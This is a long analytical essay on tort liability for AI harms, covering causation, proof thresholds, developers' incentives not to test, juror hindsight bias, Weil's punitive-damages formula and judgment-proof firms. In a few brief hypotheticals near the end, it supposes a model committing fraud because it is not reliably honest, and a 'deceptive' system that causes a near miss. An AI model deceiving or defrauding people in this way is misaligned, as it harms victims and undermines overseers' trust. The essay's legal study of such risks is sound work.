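Even if the clinic proves but-for cause, the developer can argue that the criminal's decision to release the worm was an intervening cause, which breaks the chain between the developer's carelessness and the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, modern courts tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Many developers would find that awkward to claim, because they have publicly acknowledged that criminals might misuse their models.

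Foreseeability is a flexible concept, though, and judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. Lior (2024), in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, treats proximate cause as a way to limit liability for such reasons. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits socially undesirable. The clinic might therefore win in one state and lose in another.

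The closest precedent for a catastrophe may be *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites in discussing stolen models. The case arose from the anthrax letters of 2001, one of which killed the plaintiff's husband. Florida's supreme court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The case also suggests that a catastrophe might be easier to trace than a bank fraud, because governments put far more effort into finding the culprit. Even so, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible.

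Some harms fail the proximate cause test however good the evidence is. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing the weights of its Llama 4 model. If terrorists used a modified copy to build a bioweapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But suppose Chinese developers learn from the model and catch up, OpenAI rushes its next model to stay ahead, and that model harms people because it was rushed. Weil concedes that no court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, and he takes this as a reason to consider regulating open releases directly. He also thinks tort law can't address election interference or political disinformation.

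If OpenAI expected to pay in full for the harm, it would have a reason to be careful, whatever Meta did. The gap is therefore most serious when the company that finally causes the harm can't pay, or when American courts can't reach it. Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI risk because he expects most AI harms to be traceable to particular systems and companies, unlike the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. By that reasoning, liability is the wrong tool for competitive pressure, because its harm is also hard to trace to particular companies.

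### The 50% threshold

In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that her account is more likely than not true. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, analysed how such a threshold affects behaviour when the cause of harm is uncertain, as when a lung cancer might have come from smoking, medical X-rays or a chemical plant.

Suppose that computer worms wreck the records of 100 clinics a year and cost each clinic $1 million. Criminals wrote some of the worms with a particular developer's model and the rest by hand. Nobody can tell which worms are which, but everyone knows the proportions. The developer is strictly liable.

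| Worms written with the model | Harm the developer causes | What it pays with a 50% threshold | What it pays in proportion to its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 60 of 100 | $60 million | $100 million | $60 million |

The developer whose model produced 40% of the worms pays nothing, because each clinic's loss probably came from another source's worm. If the developer could spend $10 million to halve the number of worms its model produces, it would prevent $20 million of harm, but it has no financial reason to do so.

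The developer with a 60% share loses to every clinic, including the 40 it never harmed. Suppose its model is worth $80 million to it and nothing to anyone else. The benefits exceed the $60 million of harm, but the developer won't release the model because it would owe $100 million. Alternatively, it might spend far too much on safety. A $70 million safeguard that reduced its worms from 60 to 35 would prevent only $25 million of harm, but the developer's share would fall to 35 out of 75, or 47%, and its bill would fall from $100 million to nothing.

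Adding more developers makes the problem worse. If four companies each cause a quarter of the harm, the threshold excuses all of them.

Proportional liability corrects both errors. If the developer causes m of the harms and other people cause b, each of the m + b victims recovers a fraction m/(m + b) of her loss from the developer. The developer pays for m harms in total, so preventing one harm saves it exactly the damages for one harm.

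The threshold is also a problem under negligence, even if the clinics can identify the model. Suppose that criminals wrote 40 worms with it and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented ten of them. The chance that the missing safeguards caused any particular clinic's loss is only 25%, so all 40 clinics lose their suits. Under proportional liability, each clinic receives $250,000, and the total of $10 million equals the harm the carelessness caused. Stremitzer and Tabbach confirm mathematically that this rule makes a careless defendant bear exactly the consequences of falling short of due care.

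They also cite evidence that courts are often more generous to plaintiffs than the threshold implies. Once a plaintiff proves to the required standard that the defendant's negligence raised the risk, she receives full damages, as in *Zuchowicz*. The developer would then owe the 40 clinics $40 million for $10 million of harm. This needn't distort its behaviour, because it can avoid liability by installing the safeguards. But if it can't tell which safeguards a court would consider adequate, it may buy some that cost more than the harm they prevent.

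### Dividing the damages

In *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, Pelled notes that courts normally give a plaintiff either a full remedy or nothing, although several doctrines allow damages discounted by probability. Wider use of proportional liability would be expensive. If a developer caused only 5% of the worms, each of the 100 clinics would still have a claim worth $50,000. If each case cost the two sides a combined $100,000, they would spend $10 million in total to transfer $5 million.

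The results would also be only roughly fair. A clinic harmed by the model would recover only 5% of its loss from the developer, and so would a clinic hit by a handwritten worm. Someone would also have to work out the 5% figure. With 100 worms a year, investigators might learn it from a sample of seized computers. A single unprecedented catastrophe would give them no sample, and the court would again have to judge one uncertain account of what happened.

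Market-share liability is a cruder way to divide damages among companies. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs said they had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. They could not identify which company had made the pills, because many companies had sold the drug and so much time had passed. California's supreme court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Lior thinks this approach could suit AI because a few companies dominate the industry, but she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything except DES.

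The reluctance makes sense for AI. The DES manufacturers all sold much the same drug, so a company that sold 20% of the pills probably caused about 20% of the cancers. AI models differ in their safeguards, so market share is a worse guide to how much harm each developer caused. Suppose that a careful developer and a careless one each have half the market, but criminals wrote ten of the 100 worms with the careful developer's model and 90 with the careless one's. If liability follows market share, each pays $50 million. If the careful developer eliminates its ten worms, it prevents $10 million of harm, but its own bill falls by only $5 million, and its rival's falls by the same amount. A developer with a tenth of the market would keep only a tenth of the saving.

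A court could divide damages by each model's contribution to the risk instead of by sales. This would restore the incentive but require estimates of how dangerous each model was. The court would need a measure other than sales anyway for models that people download for free. Because the industry's products differ so much, better records of how people use each model would probably help victims more than a new rule for dividing damages.

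### Reasons not to look

Developers hold most of the records and expertise, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives them a reason to produce less evidence. A company that tests its model and records the results may be able to show a jury that it was careful. But the same documents may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused her injury and that the company knew of the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages.

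He thinks the temptation is stronger for AI developers than for makers of chemicals or cars, whose regulators can demand tests and disclosure. California and New York do now require some safety protocols from frontier developers. He sees no reason to think AI developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not assume they care only about money.

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that will do $100 million of harm. Testing is free and would reveal the flaw, and a $30 million repair would cut the harm to $20 million. Victims can trace a harm to the model 20% of the time if the developer has never tested for the flaw and 60% of the time if the developer has test records. Courts treat both failing to test and failing to repair a known flaw as negligent. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars and leaves out punitive damages.

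| | Never tests | Tests and repairs | Tests and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | 20 | 42 | 60 |
| Developer's cost under negligence | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The developer saves $22 million by staying ignorant under strict liability but only $10 million under negligence, because a strictly liable developer that tests and repairs also pays for some of the harm that remains after the repair. Ramakrishnan gives a similar reason for thinking strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to a company. If victims could always trace the harm, staying ignorant would cost the developer $100 million under either rule, so it would test.

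He accepts that negligence is worse in another respect, since under that rule a company's records can also prove its carelessness. If courts did not consider it negligent to skip the tests, a developer that skipped them would owe nothing under a negligence rule, and would be more tempted to stay ignorant than under strict liability. Strict liability would not make a company's records harmless either, because evidence that it behaved badly could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

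Ramakrishnan applies the same argument to the choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model on the company's own servers. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely and harder to trace, so requiring proof of causation encourages the riskier choice. Under negligence, he says, the company must also consider that a jury might find the release careless, which it need not do under strict liability. This advantage of negligence is real but limited, because a jury considers whether the release was careless only if a victim can connect her injury to the model. The advantage therefore depends on courts being as lenient about causation as he expects.

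Weil's formula for punitive damages might not discourage testing in the same way, because the award depends on how large the risk reasonably appeared beforehand. Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of carrying $20 billion of expected catastrophic harm and a 90% chance of carrying none, so the estimate is $2 billion. A conclusive test would change the estimate to either $20 billion or zero. The average is still $2 billion, but the developer can repair or withhold a model that fails. The developer therefore benefits from testing if jurors treat an untested model as risky, but is again better off not testing if they accept ignorance as an excuse.

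### Evidence from data breaches

The best evidence on whether companies behave like this comes from their responses to cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. After an attack, a company's outside lawyers often hire the investigators, because courts are more likely to keep a report confidential if it was part of legal advice.

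None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Some lawyers also kept security recommendations out of writing. They feared that a client would carry out three of nine recommendations and then suffer another attack that one of the other six would have prevented.

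The lawyers mostly said they were worried about lawsuits. Several had changed their practice after a court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to give an investigator's report to the people suing it. One lawyer said they used to get a written report in about 75% of cases, and now did without one in more than 75%.

Investigators thought that clients learned less when there was no written report. Technical staff had no document to show managers when asking for money, and companies could not check years later whether they had fixed the problems. Reports were also more likely when the findings were flattering, so companies had the poorest records of their worst failures.

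The interviews are fairly convincing evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses written records, although they are people's own accounts of their work, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks. The interviews are weaker evidence that this fear would stop a developer from testing a model, because the companies still investigated, even if they wrote less down. For that claim, Ramakrishnan relies mainly on experience with toxic substances, citing 1997 work by the legal scholars Margaret Berger and Wendy Wagner on why manufacturers may prefer not to test their products.

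An early AI case shows that liability can also give companies a reason to investigate. In its answer to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI says in its defence that it tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that a published scorecard shows the model passed. The prospect of lawsuits can therefore make a good test result valuable, though a bad one is still dangerous to have on file, as it was for the companies with embarrassing breaches.

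### Making ignorance expensive

Schwarcz and colleagues would let companies keep their investigators' work confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but require them to disclose specific forensic facts and analysis. Investigators could then write frankly, and victims and regulators would still learn what happened. A similar rule for AI might protect internal discussion of a dangerous test result while requiring the developer to disclose the result itself.

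Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalize developers for failing to investigate risks. A developer that lost a suit would owe damages beyond the victim's loss if it had not found and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. Legislatures could impose the same penalty on a developer that had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. After certain catastrophes, directors and senior managers who had failed to hire such outsiders would have to pay with their own money. He would consider similar penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer uses, if it might have prevented the catastrophe.

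In the hidden-flaw example, doubling the damages for a developer that never tested would raise its expected cost from $20 million to $40 million. That is enough to make testing worthwhile under negligence, where testing and repairing costs $30 million, but not under strict liability, where it costs $42 million. The penalty would have to be larger if harms were harder to trace. If victims could trace only 2% of them, not testing would have an expected cost of $2 million with ordinary damages, and even damages of ten times the loss would not make the developer test.

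Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties could fully counteract the incentive not to investigate, since they take effect only after someone has sued and won. He would therefore also require developers by law to investigate their models, and give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly before anyone is hurt.

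## Hindsight bias and what juries can estimate

Suppose the clinic has traced the worm to the developer's model. In a negligence suit, the jury must still decide whether the developer was careless, considering only what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. Roese and Vohs note in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that many countries have such a rule. But jurors hear the case after the worm has done its damage, and hindsight bias will make that damage look more predictable than it was.

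Critics fear that hindsight bias will lead juries to punish careful developers. Weil's proposal for punitive damages would give jurors the even harder task of estimating the probability of a catastrophe that never happened.

### Judging a decision before and after the accident

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in an experiment that Rachlinski (2000) describes in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*. Students read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in victory for either side, or in a stalemate with or without a peace treaty. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing. He then asked all the students how likely each outcome would have seemed without knowing the result. Each of the four groups rated the outcome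 it had been told as more likely than the other students did.

Rachlinski attributes the bias to conclusions that people draw from an outcome without noticing. Students who heard that the British won probably decided that weapons and training matter more than knowing the terrain. They still believed this when they tried to ignore the result.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight bias on judgments of negligence. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or a loose boat could jam under the bridge and flood the neighbours. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's test, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

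One group of students heard the evidence as a planning committee deciding whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence as jurors, after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. Of the 25 committee members, 6 would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

In Hastie, Schkade and Payne's *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), people eligible for jury service watched a video about a railroad that kept running trains on track declared hazardous. A third of those who knew of no accident thought the trains should stop, while two-thirds of those who knew of an accident called the railroad reckless, a finding that allows punitive damages.

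The table includes these results and two others from a review of the research, Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016).

| Decision that participants judged | Disapproved without knowing of an accident or attack | Disapproved after learning of one |
|---|---|---|
| City leaves a drawbridge unattended in winter | 24% | 57% |
| Railroad keeps running trains on hazardous track | 33% | 67% |
| The same railroad, with judges as participants | 15% | 25% |
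| Therapist takes limited precautions with a dangerous patient | 9% | 24% |

Wittlin infers that the bias matters most in close cases. People were divided about the bridge and the railroad from the start, and learning of the accident turned the minority who favored more precautions into a majority. Most people thought the therapist had done enough, even when they knew that the patient had become violent. One meta-analysis of 122 studies found a small effect and estimated that it would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people. Another, of 95 studies, found a small to medium effect.

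Experts disagree about the risks of frontier models and have few past incidents to consult. In lawsuits over these models, jurors could therefore often reasonably find for either side before they consider the harm that occurred.

The evidence on judges is mixed. In a study by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001), federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how well they could have predicted it. But when the same researchers asked 900 judges whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, knowing what the search had found made no difference to their answers. In the railroad case, the gap between the two groups of judges was not statistically significant. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a later experiment that did find the bias in judges who assessed negligence in a criminal case.

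A related error, outcome bias, persists even when everyone knows the probability. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, cites an experiment in which people learned that 8% of patients die from a heart operation. They still judged the surgeon's decision to operate more harshly if the patient had died. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors also used the severity of an injury to decide whether a defendant was liable, although in law severity bears only on the amount of damages. Better forecasts of AI risk would therefore not remove the whole problem.

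### Whether instructions help

Warning jurors about hindsight bias made little difference to their verdicts in an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski. A judge reminded about half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

Other attempts to reduce hindsight bias have worked better. In an experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, 29% of participants who did not know the outcome thought that a board had been negligent. Of those who knew it, 57% thought so, but only 37% did when the defence lawyer had warned them that the plaintiff wanted to turn them into Monday-morning quarterbacks. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) considers an instruction to jurors promising.

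The most reliable way to reduce hindsight bias is to have people write down how things might have gone differently, or estimate the odds of specific alternatives. Judges can hardly require jurors to do this, although Wittlin suggests that a judge deciding a case alone should.

Courts can also hold one trial on liability and a later one on damages. When a federal court in Illinois experimented with this, defendants won more than half of the split trials but only about a third of the ordinary ones. Splitting a trial might help a developer whose model had harmed a few patients, but it would do little after a catastrophe, because every potential juror would already know how bad it had been.

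### From negligence to strict liability

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 5% a year. The operator would cost $100,000 and prevent only $50,000 of expected damage, so the city is right not to hire the operator. Under an accurate negligence rule, the city would owe nothing. But if juries hold it liable after every flood, it pays $50,000 a year on average, just as it would under strict liability. It still won't hire one, because paying for floods is cheaper.

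The dog owner who expected jurors to demand a muzzle bought one, but that makes sense only if they give him credit for it. If they would blame him for any bite, whatever he did, the muzzle no longer protects him from liability and he goes back to using only the leash. Moderate hindsight bias can therefore lead to excessive precautions, while extreme bias creates the same incentives as strict liability.

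Hindsight bias is an awkward objection to Weil, who wants strict liability anyway. Peters notes that Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen recommended wider use of strict liability as a remedy for the bias. The objection is more serious for Ramakrishnan, because biased juries would remove much of the protection that negligence gives careful developers.

Peters doubts that the laboratory results fully carry over to real trials. Real jurors deliberate, hear lawyers argue both sides and know that their verdict matters. In the railroad experiment, 74% of people who gave an opinion as ordinary citizens were against the company after the accident, but only 59% of those who acted as jurors and heard closing arguments were. Other biases, such as suspicion of plaintiffs' motives, favour defendants, and many victims never sue. Correcting only the errors that favour plaintiffs could make the overall result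 worse.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may also underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the jurors could have been closer to the truth than the committee. That possibility is hard to dismiss for AI, because developers have to judge speculative risks and have money at stake in the answer.

### Custom, standards and rules of evidence

Rachlinski thinks courts have adapted to the bias without psychologists explaining it to them. Courts cannot make jurors forget an outcome, so they keep some evidence from the jury or compare the defendant's conduct with a standard that existed before the outcome.

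A plaintiff usually can't prove carelessness by showing that the defendant fixed the problem after the accident. A developer could therefore retrain its model after a near miss without giving the plaintiff an argument that it had been careless. Courts also dismiss many suits in which a bad outcome is the only evidence of negligence.

They make an exception for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, such as a surgical team leaving a sponge inside a patient. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would similarly let a jury hear a case because a model had committed something like a crime. But the sponge is strong evidence of carelessness only because careful surgical teams almost never leave one behind. If nobody yet knows how to make models reliably honest, as Weil maintains, a careful developer's model might commit fraud almost as often as a careless developer's, and the fraud would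 then be weak evidence of carelessness.

Standards set in advance protect some defendants more fully. A doctor who follows accepted medical practice is not liable for malpractice, and company directors are not liable for decisions that were merely negligent. In most other cases, following custom or a safety regulation counts in the defendant's favour but does not rule out liability.

These standards currently help plaintiffs more than they help AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat breaking a safety rule or ignoring industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, but usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary rather than sufficient. A jury may therefore still think that a developer that followed every rule should have done more.

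Courts could make compliance with industry practice a complete defence. This would largely remove hindsight from the verdict, but a handful of companies would then set their own standard of care. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few other tug owners supplied radios either, but Hand concluded that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

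### What strict liability leaves for the jury

Proponents can reply that strict liability removes the question of reasonable care, so a jury has less to get wrong. This is a good answer for compensatory damages. The jury must still decide whether the harm was foreseeable enough for proximate cause, but it no longer has to judge the developer's choices as if it didn't know how they turned out.

The Rhode Island bill would have brought back some of that difficulty, because it excused the developer from strict liability if the user could reasonably have anticipated what the model did. A juror with hindsight bias might decide that the user should have anticipated it, which would help the developer and leave the victim to sue the user.

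Punitive damages present a much larger problem. Weil's formula starts with N, the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he suggests that specialists could estimate N one route to catastrophe at a time. They would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the model could follow the route, and another to estimate the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they considered gives a minimum for N, since they may have missed some.

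Suppose jurors consider a single route to catastrophe. They estimate a 10% chance that the model is capable of following it and a 2% chance that a capable model would do so. Multiplying the two gives the 0.2% in Weil's clinical trial example, so for a $1 trillion catastrophe, N is $2 billion. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, N could be anywhere from about $220 million to $18 billion. Weil would let jurors choose any figure that a reasonable person should have reached at the time. Each side would hire experts, and most of their estimates could fall within a range this wide.

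Hindsight bias might raise or lower the jury's estimate. Jurors might see the patients' injuries as proof that the system was terribly dangerous. Or, like Fischhoff's students, they might decide that the actual outcome, a limited failure that somebody caught, was always the likely one. The experiments concern events that happened, whereas this catastrophe did not, and none of them tested which error people make after a near miss.

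### Whether jurors should learn from the near miss

Weil seems to give jurors conflicting instructions. In his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, he argues that a jury will be better informed than a regulator was beforehand, because the way a system failed shows how risky it was to deploy. But in his article for safety researchers, he says jurors should not let the fact that the harm occurred change their estimate of the catastrophic risk, since nobody knew it would occur when the developer made its decision.

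Work on the law of evidence suggests how to reconcile them. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) argues that scholars have confused hindsight bias with a rational use of outcomes to judge what other people believed. Wittlin develops the point with an imaginary set of 100 good and 100 bad decisions. A quarter of the good decisions turn out badly, as do three-quarters of the bad ones. Anyone who learns that a decision turned out badly should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it was a bad one from 50% to 75%.

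In the drug trial, for example, the jury does not know whether the developer's test results pointed to a 0.2% chance of catastrophe or only 0.02%, and at first considers the two equally likely. If systems with the worse results are ten times as likely to produce a near miss, then after the near miss the odds are ten to one that this developer had the worse results. The jury's average estimate of N rises from $1.1 billion to about $1.8 billion. It can't rise above $2 billion, because that is the most that the information available at the time would have justified.

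Weil's two statements are compatible on this reading. The near miss can be evidence of what the developer knew, but jurors may not treat the developer as if it had known about the near miss. Weil comes close to saying this in his interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, where he says that jurors can update on the failure but should not "over-update", and that the failure may reveal what the developer knew or should have known.

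The students in the flood experiment heard all the evidence the city had, so they had no such reason to rely on the outcome. Jurors in a case against a developer will often lack the company's records, which makes the outcome more useful to them. Wittlin adds that letting jurors consider it pressures a defendant with better evidence to produce it. This would give developers some reason to keep the records that Ramakrishnan fears liability discourages them from creating.

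The reconciliation also weakens Weil's claim that juries have an advantage over regulators. If the near miss reveals a danger that no reasonable test would have found, jurors learn something important about the risk, but under his definition of N they may not use it.

He could drop that restriction and let jurors estimate the risk using everything they now know. For deterrence, this is sometimes exactly right. Suppose the 0.2% was an average of two possibilities. There was a 10% chance that the system was deceptive and carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it was harmless. Suppose also that a deceptive system always causes a near miss and a harmless one never does. After a near miss, a fully informed jury would put N at 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion.

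The table shows what the developer, at deployment, would expect to pay, given a 10% chance of a near miss and ignoring any limit on its assets. The correct figure is $2 billion. The rows show the two readings of Weil's formula, one dividing N by the harm patients actually suffered and the other by the smaller amount expected beforehand.

| | N estimated as of deployment | N updated after the near miss |
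|---|---|---|
| Award based on actual harm | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Award based on expected harm | $2 billion | $20 billion |

A court should therefore make exactly one of the two corrections. If it makes neither, the developer pays a tenth of the expected harm, and if it makes both, the developer pays ten times the expected harm. (Updating also makes the developer pay too little if some deceptive systems cause no near miss, because nobody sues over those.) Jurors who made a small mistake in following Weil's instructions could set an award ten times too high or too low, even if their experts agreed on every probability.

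### How juries set punitive damages

Jurors agree more about blame than about money. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, gave personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous each defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic. A dollar scale has no upper end, so two equally angry people can choose very different sums.

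*Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two real, identical cases that car owners brought against BMW in Alabama, in the same court and before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

Weil told Filan that he could accept noisy awards, provided juries were not systematically biased and their figures roughly tracked the risk. Developers respond to the average award they expect, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But they cancel only if the developer can pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, which is also the most the developer can pay, and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer pays either $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of only $6 billion.

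The figures may not reflect the risk either. Kahneman and colleagues found that awards depended heavily on the size of the company and on how badly the plaintiff was hurt. If juries set awards that way in AI cases, a developer that halved the chance of a catastrophe would save nothing unless it also reduced the injuries or became a smaller company. Hanson's checklist relies on judgments closer to the kind jurors make consistently, which is an argument for it even though it is crude.

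Jurors may also punish a company for thinking about risk explicitly. In research published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to impose higher damages on a carmaker that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The damages tended to be higher still when the company had placed a higher value on each life, although a higher value should make a company more careful. An AI developer that wrote down a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and released its model anyway would have produced the estimate that Weil's formula requires, but the plaintiff's lawyer would probably read that estimate to the jury.

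Other scholars dispute how much these experiments show. Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, called an article by Viscusi and Hastie about judges and juries a "failure of a social science case for change." In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, Viscusi and Hastie (2002) replied that he had misrepresented their research, and maintained that juries are poorly suited to managing risk because they have no experience of it. Critics of related experiments have objected that researchers asked mock jurors to decide questions of law.

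Ordinary jury verdicts look less erratic than the famous ones. According to *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, the media and commercial verdict-reporting services give a distorted picture of verdicts. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues studied court records in the 1990s and found that juries seldom awarded punitive damages, and that when they did, the amounts rose fairly predictably with compensatory damages.

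This is a good defence of juries in general, but it doesn't help Weil much. He needs awards that depend on a catastrophe that didn't happen, and an award that tracks compensatory damages doesn't reflect that catastrophe. Nobody has tested whether jurors can do what his formula requires.

### The constitutional limits

Even if a jury calculated the award correctly, a judge might have to reduce it. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids grossly excessive punitive damages. In Weil's drug trial, the award is $20 million for each patient's $100,000 of harm, or 200 times the compensatory damages.

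| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Ratio | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Overturned |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Overturned |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Returned to the state court |

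In *BMW v. Gore*, an Alabama case, BMW had repainted a damaged car and sold it as new. The jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's supreme court halved. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar behaviour.

In *State Farm*, which concerned an insurer's treatment of a customer, the Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. It left room for exceptions, such as when an especially bad act causes little financial loss. It also said that when compensatory damages are already substantial, even a ratio of one to one may be the limit. At nine to one, the 100 patients would receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion that Weil's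 formula requires.

Weil accepts that courts dislike punitive damages that are many times the actual loss, but says that some precedents support them. *TXO* is the most helpful. An oil company had used a baseless legal claim to try to avoid paying royalties, and its victims had lost only the $19,000 they spent fighting it. The main opinion compared the $10 million in punitive damages with the millions the victims would have lost if the scheme had worked. It also quoted an example very close to Weil's argument about near misses, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars to teach him to be careful.

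*Philip Morris* makes the precedent much harder to use. In that case, which a smoker's widow had brought, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also said that the potential harm used in the ratio of punitive damages to harm is potential harm to the plaintiff. Most of the harm in Weil's catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

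If the $1 trillion of harm had fallen evenly on 330 million Americans, each patient's share would have been about $3,000. Adding the full $3,000 to the $100,000 lowers the ratio only from 200 to about 194. A patient whom the drug nearly killed could claim a much larger potential harm, but that danger comes from the drug and is unrelated to N.

Weil's supporters can also point to the Court's statement in *Philip Morris* that conduct which risks harming many people may be more reprehensible than conduct which risks harming a few. Jurors could therefore consider the chance of a catastrophe when deciding how badly the developer behaved. But a formula that adds up the expected harm to everyone else and charges it to the developer looks very much like the punishment the Court prohibited.

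Courts do occasionally uphold high ratios. The Oregon courts upheld the $79.5 million award again after the Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let it stand. But that company had spent decades misleading smokers, whereas Weil would impose punitive damages on developers that showed no malice. A statute could remove the malice requirement and set heavy civil penalties for similar conduct, which would make a large award easier to defend. But it could not override the due process limit, and the version of Weil's formula that charges developers the full expected harm requires a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

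## Harms too large for any company to pay

Even if the jury calculates the damages correctly and the judge lets the award stand, the victims still have to collect it. A developer that does $5 trillion of harm and has assets of $200 billion can pay them four cents on the dollar. They may get less, because lenders with a claim on the company's data centres usually collect first.

This shortfall leads to two objections. Victims aren't fully compensated, and a company that can't lose more than it owns has too little reason to be careful. These problems need different answers. If the government paid every victim out of taxes, the victims would be compensated, but the developer would be no more careful than before. If directors expected to go to prison after a disaster, they might be very careful, but the victims of any disaster that happened anyway would get four cents on the dollar.

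### Paying the victims

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers how victims might be compensated when the injurer can't pay in full. People who understand the risk can insure themselves, as many drivers do against collisions with uninsured motorists. The government can also require potential victims to buy this insurance, or set up a public fund.

How much a public fund could cover depends on the size of the disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. A public fund could plausibly cover the damage from another Katrina. Only the national government could try to pay the larger sum, and it would be taxing much the same people it was compensating.

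No liability rule can fully compensate victims when the harm is too large for any company to pay. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to deter developers, not to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Deterrence depends on how much the developer expects to lose, regardless of who receives the money.

If a disaster destroyed the courts, though, the developer would pay nothing. A precaution that turned such a disaster into one costing $5 trillion would therefore increase the developer's expected liability. Its owners presumably have reasons other than tort law to want civilisation to survive.

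### The judgment-proof model

To analyse the second objection, Shavell changes one term in the theory of accidents. An injurer who can pay in full minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer with assets of W can't lose more than W, so under strict liability it minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If W is at least as large as H, nothing changes. If W is smaller, any reduction in risk is worth less to the injurer than to society, so the injurer stops buying precautions too soon. When H is 25 times W, it stops at a point where one more dollar of care would prevent $25 of expected harm.

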